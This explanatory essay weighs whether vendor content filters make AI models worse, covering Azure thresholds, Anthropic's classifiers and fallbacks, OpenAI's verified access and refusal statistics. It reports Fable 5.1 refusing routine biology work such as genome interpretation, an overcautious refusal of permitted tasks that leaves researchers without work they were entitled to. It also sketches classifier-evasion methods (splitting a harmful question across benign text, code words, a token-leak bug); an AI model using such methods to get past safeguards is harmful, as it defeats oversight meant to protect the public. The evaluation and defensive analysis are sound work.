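# Whether vendor content filters make AI models worse, and how to test for it

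## What a vendor content filter does, and what it means for a model to get worse

A vendor content filter is a separate system, run by the company that serves an AI model, that checks requests or answers and acts on those it flags. The same model can therefore reach users with or without a filter. The *bare model* has its external filter switched off, so it refuses only what its developer trained it to refuse. The *filtered system* is the model plus its filter, including whatever the filter does after it flags something. Microsoft runs such a filter on its Azure cloud, Cloudflare offers one in its gateway for AI traffic, and Slack builds one into its workplace assistant.

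Filters are meant to catch harmful material that a model's training lets through. They also make mistakes, so a customer can get an error message in reply to a harmless question. In some tests, a filtered system even seems to fail more often than the model alone, as in one test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on Azure. To judge such a result, a reader needs to know what the filter does to a request and which kind of "worse" the tester measured.

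### One request, step by step

Suppose a psychiatrist asks an AI service to write a clinical note from the transcript of a session in which a patient talked about self-harm. A filtered system handles the request in four steps.

1. Input check. A classifier (a smaller model trained to sort text into categories) reads the request and rates how harmful it looks. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the filter can stop the request here, and the main model never sees it.
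2. Generation. The main model writes an answer, which may itself be a refusal.
3. Output check. A classifier rates the answer in the same way.
4. Action. The filter blocks, changes, labels or reroutes whatever it flagged. Anything else goes to the user.

A vendor doesn't have to run both checks. Cloudflare's *Introducing Guardrails in AI Gateway* (2025) describes a filter that lets customers moderate prompts, responses or both, and choose whether to block content or only flag it. The psychiatrist example resembles a real case. Müller (2025) complained on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum that Azure's self-harm filter was blocking session transcripts from licensed clinicians, who had their patients' consent.

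According to Microsoft, Azure's input filter checks only the latest user message for the four main harm categories, so the same transcript could pass if it appeared earlier in the conversation. For agents, which are models that call outside tools, Microsoft has added two more checks in preview. One covers the tool call the agent proposes, and the other covers what the tool returns. If an agent has its own filter settings, they override those of the underlying model.

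### Azure's categories, thresholds and error codes

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists four harm categories: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. The classifiers rate each text as safe, low, medium or high in each category. As of June 2026, Microsoft set the default threshold at medium in all four categories for both prompts and answers.

| Severity | What Microsoft puts there | Default treatment |
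|---|---|---|
| Safe | Sensitive terms in neutral settings such as news, medicine or statistics | Passes |
| Low | Prejudiced views, mild depictions in fiction, personal experiences | Passes |
| Medium | Graphic depictions, bullying, content that promotes harmful acts | Filter blocks |
| High | Extremist content, explicit depictions, endorsement of serious harm | Filter blocks |

The detailed definitions cover more than these summaries suggest. Microsoft rates historical references to genocide as medium severity for violence even when the text doesn't endorse it, although it also lists history among the safe contexts. Under self-harm, a personal account that includes seeking professional help is rated low, while wishes or personal experiences about suicide are rated medium. A psychiatric transcript could easily contain both. If the filter blocks such a transcript, it may be applying its definitions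 correctly, in which case a clinician who objects is disagreeing with the definitions.

Other classifiers give a yes-or-no result. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists three as on by default, which check for jailbreaks (prompts written to make the model break its rules), known copyrighted text, and code from public repositories. It also describes checks that are off by default, for personal data, hostile instructions hidden in documents, and claims that the supplied sources do not support.

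The Azure default also varies by deployment option and model type. Microsoft applies the medium threshold across Foundry, its catalogue of models from several developers. But for models that customers deploy through the catalogue's serverless option, it uses medium for text models, low for image models, and no filter for some other model types. The four harm classifiers were trained and tested in eight languages, and Microsoft warns that quality may vary in others.

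Any Azure customer can change the filter's threshold, separately for prompts and answers. The loosest setting blocks only high-severity content. Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch the filter off or to use *annotate-only* mode, in which the classifiers still return their ratings but block nothing. Only "managed customers" may apply, and in late 2025 Microsoft was not accepting new ones. An ordinary customer therefore cannot test the model on Azure without the filter.

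Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which filter setting is strictest. Its configuration table lists filtering at low, medium and high severity as the strictest, and this setting does block the most. Its newer guardrails pages (*guardrail* is now Microsoft's name for a bundle of filter settings) describe the low threshold as the least restrictive and the high threshold as the most restrictive, though they also state that low flags everything from low severity upwards. A tester who picks "High" to get a strict filter would probably get the loosest one available. Trying a few texts of known severity is safer than relying on the labels.

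A filter's behaviour can change even when its settings stay the same. jaehyung1.lee (2026), a customer writing from LG Electronics, reported that content Azure had previously blocked now received lower severity ratings, and asked whether the filter had become more accurate or less sensitive. It is hard to tell from outside, so a comparison between last month's filtered run and this month's unfiltered one could reflect a change in the filter as well as its effect.

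The response the caller's program receives depends on where the filter intervened. The status codes below are standard for web requests, where 200 means success and 400 means the server rejected the request.

| Event | Status | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks the prompt | 400 | An error with the code `content_filter` and no answer |
| Filter blocks the answer | 200 | `finish_reason` reads `content_filter`, usually with no text |
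| Filter blocks the answer during streaming | 200 | The text up to the flagged passage, then `content_filter` |
| Filter is down or too slow | 200 | The full, unfiltered answer, with a `content_filter_error` in the results |
| Model refuses of its own accord | 200 | Ordinary text with an ordinary `finish_reason` |

The error for a blocked prompt can also include a severity for each category and mark the categories that caused the block, as in an example in Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an older version of the documentation. A tester can use these details to sort blocks by cause. The outage row is easy to overlook, but a program that doesn't check for that error will record some of the bare model's answers as the filtered system's.

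### What follows a flag

There are four things a filter can do with flagged material.

A filter can *block* a request or answer, withholding it and returning an error, a blank or a stock message. It can also *annotate* the request or answer, attaching a label and letting it through without changing the user's answer. Azure offers both options, and its check for personal data can also report that it redacted something.

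*Rewriting* means replacing a flagged answer with a safer one. Slack may modify or block requests and generated content, and it often steers the user with an AI-generated reply. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, a study from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) built a rewriting stage that regenerates a flagged answer, runs the new text through the same filter once, and blocks it if the filter flags it again. A harmful rewrite still reaches the user if the filter misses it.

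The fourth action is *fallback*, which sends a flagged request to another, usually less capable model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. The user gets an answer, but from a model they did not choose.

All four differ from a refusal that the developer trained into the model. The model produces a trained refusal as part of its answer, and removing the filter does not remove it. Microsoft's *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, a training exercise, has students ask for an offensive joke about Scotsmen and warns them that the model may "self-censor" in cases the filter would not block.

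Users do confuse the two. Mujtaba (2026) reported "I cannot assist" replies on Azure with the filters at their lowest blocking level. Another forum member attributed these to a built-in safety layer that customers cannot configure, but gave no evidence ruling out an ordinary trained refusal, which would produce the same words. Turning a filter off also doesn't always leave the bare model, because vendors can keep other protections running. Slack's "None" option, for example, removes its content safety filters but keeps the rest of its guardrails.

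### False positives and false negatives

A *false positive* is a harmless request or answer that the filter flags, and a *false negative* is a harmful one that it misses. Microsoft uses the same definitions and advises customers who find either error to adjust the severity threshold, which generally reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

In a hypothetical example, a model with no filter answers 1,000 requests, and 50 of the answers are harmful. The vendor then adds a filter that checks answers and blocks the ones it flags.

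| | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Harmless answers | 38 (false positives) | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

This filter is fairly good, catching 80% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagging only 4% of the harmless ones. Yet 38 of its 78 blocks, nearly half, are of harmless answers, because harmless answers are much more common. If only 5 answers in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about nine blocks in ten would be mistakes. This loss of harmless answers to false positives is called *over-blocking*.

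The counts also depend on who decides what is harmful. A blocked history lesson on genocide may be a correct flag under the vendor's definitions, but it is a false positive if the tester asks whether the answer could hurt anyone. Hu and colleagues take the customer's point of view. Their end-to-end measure counts every block on a harmless prompt as a false positive, whatever the hidden answer would have contained.

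### Three meanings of "worse"

People who say a filter makes a model worse may mean that users get fewer useful answers, that more harm results, or that the system scores lower on a test, and each of these requires a different measure.

For the first, Hu and colleagues define *usefulness* as the share of all requests for which the user is shown a harmless and relevant answer. Their graders rate relevance on a three-point scale and count a refusal as relevant if it engages with what the person asked. A generic refusal gets the lowest score. Blocking a harmful prompt therefore lowers usefulness if the model without the filter would have explained its refusal and suggested where to find help.

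For harm, they use *harmful exposure*, the share of all requests that end with a harmful answer being shown. This measure leaves out help, such as a crisis line, that is lost when the filter withholds an answer, so a tester who cares about that has to score it separately.

The test score is usually reported as a *failure rate*, the share of test prompts in a category for which the system's outcome is scored as wrong or unsafe. This rate depends on how blanks are treated, which is already fixed in the other two measures.

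Suppose that 900 of the bare model's 950 harmless answers in the example above were relevant, and that all 38 false positives were among those 900.

| Measure | Bare model | Filtered system |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Harmful exposure | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Failure rate, if a block counts as a failure | 10.0% | 13.8% |
| Failure rate, if a block counts as a pass | 10.0% | 6.0% |

The filter cut harmful exposure by four fifths and lost about one in 24 useful answers. With the same filter and the same answers, the filtered model can look clearly worse or clearly better on the test, depending on one line in the scoring rules.

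The denominator can also mislead. Some testers leave out blocked requests and report harmful answers as a share of the answers shown, which here gives 10 out of 922, or 1.1%. Hu and colleagues treat that figure as secondary because a vendor can improve it mechanically by blocking more. Extra blocks do lower the figure when they fall mostly on harmful answers, but blocking another 422 harmless ones would raise it to 10 out of 500, or 2%. Harmful exposure would stay at 1%, so a filter that over-blocks can look less safe than a careful one just because of the denominator.

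Hu and colleagues also point out that a filter which can only remove answers cannot make the bare model more useful. A filter that rewrites answers can, by turning a harmful answer into a safe and relevant one. Similarly, blocking cannot increase exposure to harmful answers on single questions when the model's answers are held fixed. If a tester switches on a block-only filter and records more harmful answers shown than before, the model may have answered differently the second time, as language models often do, or the scoring may have changed between runs. A *filter-induced regression* is a worse outcome on the same prompts caused by switching the filter on, so neither of these would count as one.

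## The case that filters remove harm at an acceptable price

Defenders of vendor content filters make two claims. The first is that a filter that only hides answers cannot show users more harmful material than the model would show without it. The second is that filters are worth using even though they also block harmless requests. Some vendors deliberately set their filters to block too much, because they think one missed harmful request could do far more damage than many wrongly blocked harmless ones.

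There is a short proof that filters remove harm. Whether their drawbacks are acceptable is a judgement, and most of the figures behind it come from the vendors.

### Why hiding answers cannot raise exposure

Suppose the bare model answers N requests. For each request, let h be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let s be 1 if the user sees the answer and 0 if the filter hides it. Harmful exposure then obeys

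$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i s_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

The left side describes the filtered system, and the right side describes the bare model, which shows every answer and so has s = 1 throughout. The filter only changes some values of s from 1 to 0, so each harmful answer either still counts or drops out. The two sides differ by the number of harmful answers the filter hid, divided by N.

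This *subtraction argument* depends on five conditions.

1. The underlying answer is unchanged. If the model writes something different when the filter is on, h is no longer the same on both sides.
2. The filter only hides. A filter that rewrites or reroutes can put a new harmful answer in place of the old one.
3. The exchange is a single turn. In a longer conversation, a block can change what the user asks next.
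4. Blocked prompts stay in the denominator, as they do in harmful exposure.
5. Withholding an answer does no harm. The formula gives every blank a score of zero.

The inequality holds for bad filters too. A filter that blocked requests at random would satisfy it, and one that blocked everything would reduce harmful exposure to zero. So the argument rules out one kind of damage but doesn't show that a filter is worth having.

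Fallback breaks the second condition, but the argument survives in a weaker form. Let g be 1 if the fallback model's answer to a request is harmful. Harmful exposure becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[h_i s_i + g_i(1-s_i)\bigr]$$

Harm stays at or below the bare model's level as long as the fallback model gives no more harmful answers to flagged requests than the main model would have. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects this condition to hold because its fallback models are less capable. That seems reasonable for weapons and hacking, where a harmful answer takes skill to write. It's less convincing for hate speech, which a weak model can write about as well as a strong one.

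### What Constitutional Classifiers removed, and at what cost

The best-documented figures on the harm filters remove and their drawbacks come from Anthropic's filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a *constitution*, a list of plain-language rules for permitted and forbidden content. They had a language model write example requests and answers for each rule, varied the examples with translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, and trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's input. The other scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold.

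Their prototype resisted attacks but refused too many requests to be usable. The team invited 405 people to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a field. On a sample of participants' prompts, about 14% of attacks succeeded against the model's trained refusals alone, and 0.5% succeeded with both classifiers on. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

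In that test, one apparent universal jailbreak came from a bug that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. A tester measuring s should therefore record what reached the user as well as the classifier's verdict, since flagged text can still get through.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that took less computing to run. It was aimed at chemical weapons and had more examples of permitted content and recalibrated thresholds. In automated tests it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%. The team had kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training, so the 86% doesn't measure how often ordinary attacks succeed. With the filter, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and computing rose by 23.7%. False positives rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

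Those results are now out of date. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a harmful question through harmless text, such as a computer program, and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that its answer looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question.

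The replacement works in two stages. A *linear probe*, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing), screens every exchange. It sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier that reads the question and answer together. The system then uses the combined scores to determine whether to refuse. Since the first stage only sends exchanges to the second, it can flag many harmless ones without users noticing.

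| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe (final) | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in computing overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% on traffic for Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

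Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The company reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the figures come from different tests with different rules and models. In Cunningham and colleagues' table, the previous generation refused 0.073% of traffic, so the final system cut refusals by about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one.

The evidence on the final system's robustness is also limited. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. A second would have raised the rate to 0.010 per thousand attempts, above both intermediate designs.

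The 0.05% figure comes from a month of *shadow deployment* on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a trial in which the classifier scores live traffic without acting on it. Anthropic's summary describes the figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries the system would refuse, including any harmful ones. By their definition, it is an upper limit on the share of traffic that the system would have wrongly refused.

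### Most flags can be wrong even when the filter is good

In the earlier example, about nine blocks in ten were mistakes once only 5 answers in 1,000 were harmful. The most dangerous requests are probably rarer still. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter detects 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests:

- 100 are harmful, and the filter flags 99 of them.
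- 999,900 are harmless, and the filter flags 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are correct, or about 1 in 100, so a user who sees this filter's block message has almost certainly asked for something harmless.

Catching more harmful requests barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If the filter caught all 100, still only about 1 flag in 100 would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share to about 1 in 11. Even the final system of Cunningham and colleagues flags 500 requests in a million, so if 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, at most one in five of its flags would be correct. That last figure is only an illustration, because they don't report how common harmful requests were.

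A defender can accept all this and still want the filter. It stops 99 of 100 harmful requests and lets through 99% of harmless ones, but harmless requests are so much more common that it blocks 101 of them for each harmful one it catches. The filter is worth using if an average harmful request would do more than 101 times the damage of a wrong block.

Stopping one offensive joke probably wouldn't justify wrongly blocking many harmless requests, but stopping real help with a biological weapon could justify wrongly blocking millions. Falling back to another model makes each mistake less harmful, because the user still gets an answer, though usually from a weaker model. The argument for a filter is therefore much stronger in some categories than in others, and a vendor can't use the danger of bioweapons to justify a strict setting for hate speech.

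### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag requests it knows are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this zone of over-blocking the *safety margin*. If requests were ranked from clearly safe to clearly dangerous, an ordinary filter would start blocking near the point where the danger begins. Anthropic's classifiers start well before that point, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass.

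Anthropic gives two reasons for having its classifiers also block a margin of requests that are unlikely to be dangerous. First, classifiers make mistakes, and with a margin, a dangerous request has to look much safer than it is to get through. Second, an attacker who fools the classifier slightly may reach only material inside the margin. For Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

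In a later post on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorted requests into four classes and described how it wanted the filter to handle each.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, data theft | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
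| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block "a large fraction" as safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis | Allow, though the margin causes some blocks |

*Dual use* means that the same work can serve attackers and defenders. The filter is working as Anthropic intended when it blocks a request in the third row. If the request was harmless, the block is still a false positive by the definition used here, which matches Anthropic's use of "false positive".

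On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that, according to its June statement, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

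This change is hard to defend. Anthropic also reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in the Amazon report. By Anthropic's own account, the new classifier denied attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere, and it made work harder for ordinary programmers. Its main benefits may have been a wider margin against future attacks and the return of the model, since the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

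### Why Fable 5 launched with biology blocked

Anthropic's best argument for over-blocking concerns biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) says the company "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". The company's tests had suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and harmful requests in this field are hard to tell from useful ones. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom.

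Anthropic says a narrower filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. If Anthropic would never have released the unfiltered model, the realistic alternative to the filtered Fable 5 was no Fable 5, rather than the unfiltered model critics compare it with.

A precedent for holding a model back came in April 2026, when Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its capabilities and offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work. While access to such models was still restricted, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a wider release.

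The case for filters is strong for people outside biology and security. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to another model. A biologist gained much less, because the filter sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. The biologist was therefore about as well off as if Anthropic had withheld Fable 5.

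The argument also requires Anthropic to narrow the filter once it can. Anthropic did so in the August update, about two months after launch. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out more harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most of the drop was in everyday health questions, education and some clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

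In August, the 85% figure described all biology-related fallbacks, but on 1 September Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the claim as 85% fewer interventions on "medical or biology questions", which a working biologist could easily misread as a promise about their own work.

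The September announcement similarly said that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Elsewhere it described this as 60% fewer false positives. But part of the drop came from a rule change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. When a vendor permits something it used to forbid, blocks fall even if the classifier is no better at telling safe requests from dangerous ones.

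According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 continued the reductions, blocking requests roughly 55% less often than its predecessor in Anthropic's early tests. The drop was about 60% in cybersecurity and about 40% in biology. Anthropic says the protection is no weaker.

If that is right, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary, though Anthropic may still have needed them at launch. With a given classifier, a vendor can usually reduce false positives only by missing more harmful requests. A better classifier can reduce both errors, but it takes time to build. Over-blocking looks more acceptable when it's temporary, so the speed of these updates is part of the evidence for Anthropic's case.

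### Letting verified professionals through

Better classifiers can't fix every wrong block, because telling a legitimate request from a harmful one sometimes requires knowing who is asking. The owner of a program and a thief may both ask a model, in exactly the same words, to find vulnerabilities in "my code".

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) sets out a remedy of this kind. OpenAI launched the programme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had made legitimate work harder, and that its filters might affect security professionals during calibration.

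Individuals can get trusted access by verifying their identity, and businesses can request it for a whole team. Researchers who need even more permissive models can apply to an invitation-only programme. Everyone must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, including bans on creating malware and on unauthorised testing.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the filter sends suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills, and that OpenAI expects this to affect "a very small portion" of traffic. OpenAI was still running some of these checks on whole accounts, so a single mistake could reroute more than one of a customer's requests. It told affected customers that they could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access, and it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

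In 2025 Anthropic was already giving some users access without its weapons classifiers after checking their organisation, compliance with its policies and information security. Its Cyber Verification Program now has three levels of access, and Anthropic tells security professionals they may need it for work such as authorised penetration tests. A separate programme covers the life sciences. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed both programmes as routes to the company's most capable model for cybersecurity and biology.

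Verification addresses the base-rate problem well because harmful requests should be rarer among vetted professionals than among everyone who asks about exploits. A vendor can therefore relax the filter for them with less risk. One drawback is data retention. An earlier version of the Cyber Verification Program required customers to let Anthropic retain their data, and businesses whose agreements ruled that out had to set up a separate workspace. Mythos 5.2 still requires 30 days of retention by default, with exceptions for some customers.

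Verification also doesn't help everyone the filter wrongly blocks. It can help penetration testers, who can prove what they do for a living. But a programmer whose routine debugging triggers Anthropic's June classifier has no special profession to prove and might not think to apply to a security programme, so only a more accurate filter would help them.

### Vendors measure their own mistakes, and users pay for them

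The main objection to this defence is that the company running the filter decides what counts as a mistake, counts the mistakes and publishes the result, while users lose the blocked answers. The figures for Fable 5's fallbacks and their later reductions are Anthropic's own, and OpenAI gives no figure, only the phrase "very small portion". Technology journalist Samuel Le Goff notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that the 55% reduction describes the company's tests, and users can't tell from it how likely the filter is to block their own requests.

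A low average can also hide a filter's heavy effect on a small group. Suppose biologists and security workers account for 4% of sessions and the filter intervenes in all of them, but in only 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall rate would be about 4.5%, consistent with Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions, even though a weaker model would have handled part of every session for biologists and security workers. The real distribution isn't public. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers as soon as they learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

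Outsiders test these filters mostly for harmful requests that get through. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bounty programme with more than 1,000 hours of testing for jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the safeguards and made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic says that in June, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. These results don't show how many harmless requests the filter stops. Anthropic pays outsiders for successful attacks, but users whose requests are wrongly blocked can usually only send feedback.

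Vendors also lose when a filter annoys paying customers, and Anthropic presented the September changes as a response to customer feedback. The steady fall in reported blocks suggests that customer pressure works. But it probably works best for large groups of customers, and the people these filters block most often are in fairly small professions.

The objection applies to the claim that the filters' drawbacks are acceptable, which depends on false-positive rates that outsiders have rarely measured. It doesn't affect the subtraction argument, because that argument needs no vendor data. Vendors could answer much of the objection by publishing false-positive rates separately for fields such as clinical medicine, biology research and security, using harmless test requests chosen by someone else. Customers can already do a little of this themselves. OpenAI's request logs show which model responded,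 so a company can count its own rerouted requests and read a sample to estimate how many were harmless.

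## The case that filters damage the systems they guard

Critics of vendor content filters argue that even if filters remove harmful answers, they also spoil legitimate work, and that a low average error rate hides how much work is affected. A filter may flag harmless wording, react to text the user didn't type, stop a long task partway, send work to a weaker model, or weaken answers without notice.

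Most of these errors deprive users of useful answers but don't refute the subtraction argument, because a filter that only hides answers still can't show users more harmful material. Rerouting and silent weakening are different because the user receives an answer that the bare model didn't write.

### Harmless words that look dangerous

A classifier learns from examples what harmful text looks like, so it can flag an innocent request that resembles those examples. dw-eastwind (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, described this happening in a quotation system for industrial safety equipment. Someone asked the system for a detection tube, a product that measures low concentrations of gas in workplaces, and Azure returned a 400 error instead of an answer. Its filter had rated the query safe in every category except one concerning physical harm, which it rated medium, the lowest level Azure blocks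 by default.

dw-eastwind suspected that the product's name contained a chemical term and that the filter had ignored the industrial setting. That is plausible but unconfirmed. A simple test would be to send the same request with a different chemical, then the same chemical in a different request, and see which change removes the block.

The filter may also have had little context, since Azure's input check normally covers only the latest user message. If that applied here, even a full explanation of the business in the system's standing instructions would not have changed the rating.

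A report like this shows that an error occurs but not how often, because people post about the request that failed and rarely about the thousands that went through. But vendors accept that the problem is real, as OpenAI did when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber.

A block of this kind makes the system less useful without changing harmful exposure, because the hidden answer was harmless. The subtraction argument holds only if withholding an answer does no harm, which may not be true when someone urgently needs safety information. Delaying a price quotation is much less serious.

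### Files, search results and memories

Giving the filter more context may not solve this, because it also gives the filter more text to misclassify. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 review everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memories and material from connectors, which link Claude to outside services. Someone who asks for a summary of a folder could therefore trigger a fallback because of a document they have never opened. Anthropic warns users that this can happen but gives no figure for how often.

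One flag can affect the rest of a conversation. After a fallback, Claude stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. The classifiers may then flag the original request again if it is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the previous message before retrying, which should work well when the user's own wording caused the flag. It would help less when the cause was a stored memory, or a web page that Claude is likely to find again.

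Vendors have a good reason to check all this material. Attackers hide instructions in documents, and attackers got past Anthropic's first classifiers by scattering pieces of a harmful question through harmless text. A filter that read only the user's latest message would miss both attacks. The critics' stronger complaint is that one suspicious file can switch a whole conversation to a weaker model.

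Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the only loss is usefulness. When switching is on, the filter does more than hide answers and also affects later turns, so two conditions of the subtraction argument fail.

### Tasks that stop halfway

LatchBio, which makes software for analysing biological data, tested Claude Fable 5.1 on its release day in September 2026. It ran the model 10,552 times on tasks in biosecurity, drug development and multi-omics, which combines several kinds of molecular data. Fable 5.1 refused every long-horizon task and nearly all the biosecurity and drug development tasks. It answered only 7 of 100 on the TxBench-PP benchmark.

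On the biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost immediately, which LatchBio took as a sign that the input classifier had blocked the request. On the other benchmarks, most refusals came after the analysis had begun. The median run stopped partway had already produced about 1,900 output tokens and executed four commands.

LatchBio suspected that the raw data had triggered many of these late refusals, which would be an example of a filter reacting to a file's contents. In 40% of the late refusals, the model had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for measurements of gene activity in single cells. That supports LatchBio's suspicion only if the model opened such files less often in completed runs.

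The refusals followed the subject matter closely:

- Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on pathogens, such as how viruses escape immunity or how bacteria resist antibiotics.
- It also refused some work where LatchBio saw less risk, such as interpreting disease-related changes in the human genome or assessing how genetic variants affect a patient's response to drugs.
- It never refused tasks on model organisms, such as zebrafish and mice, and seldom refused to write data-processing scripts.

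Some of the pathogen refusals were presumably what Anthropic intended. The human genome refusals are stronger evidence for the critics, since interpreting a patient's genes is ordinary medical research. But LatchBio tested professional biology, where Anthropic had said the previous model wasn't yet usable, so its refusal rates don't apply to ordinary users. It also had no unfiltered model to compare with, so some of the refusals could have come from the model's training.

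The tasks that Fable 5.1 did finish suggest what biologists were missing. In one, several programs gave different counts of the deletions in a genome. Fable 5.1 counted only deletions that at least two programs had found, while Opus 5 accepted every deletion any program reported and greatly overcounted. LatchBio couldn't fairly compare the two models overall, because the tasks left after the refusals were fewer and differed in difficulty from the full set.

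The later a refusal arrives, the more output it wastes, and the customer may have to pay for that output. Under Anthropic's terms for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, when a response is blocked midstream, customers pay for the input and any output that had already arrived. If another model takes over, they also pay for its answer, with a credit towards the cost of processing the conversation again. In three areas, including biology, customers pay even for refusals that arrive before any output.

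Anthropic says it charges for those early refusals in order to disrupt coordinated attacks, and that it does so where its false-positive rates are lowest. That seems to conflict with a biologist's experience, but both could be right, because a filter with a low average false-positive rate can still wrongly block a small group of users often.

A midway stop can't raise harmful exposure if the system only writes text, since the user just sees less of the answer. For agents, the formula omits damage that the stop itself could cause. An agent that has already run four commands may have changed files, and stopping it there could leave them half edited. LatchBio warned about lost progress but didn't report any damage of this kind.

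### How small error rates add up

An agent may call a model dozens or hundreds of times to finish one task. If each call has a probability p of a false positive, and any false positive ends the task, the chance that a task of n calls stops early is

$$P(\text{stopped}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless calls would stop about 39% of harmless 100-call tasks (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), assuming that errors are independent and a single block ends the task.

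| False positives per call | 10 calls | 100 calls | 500 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 91.8% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

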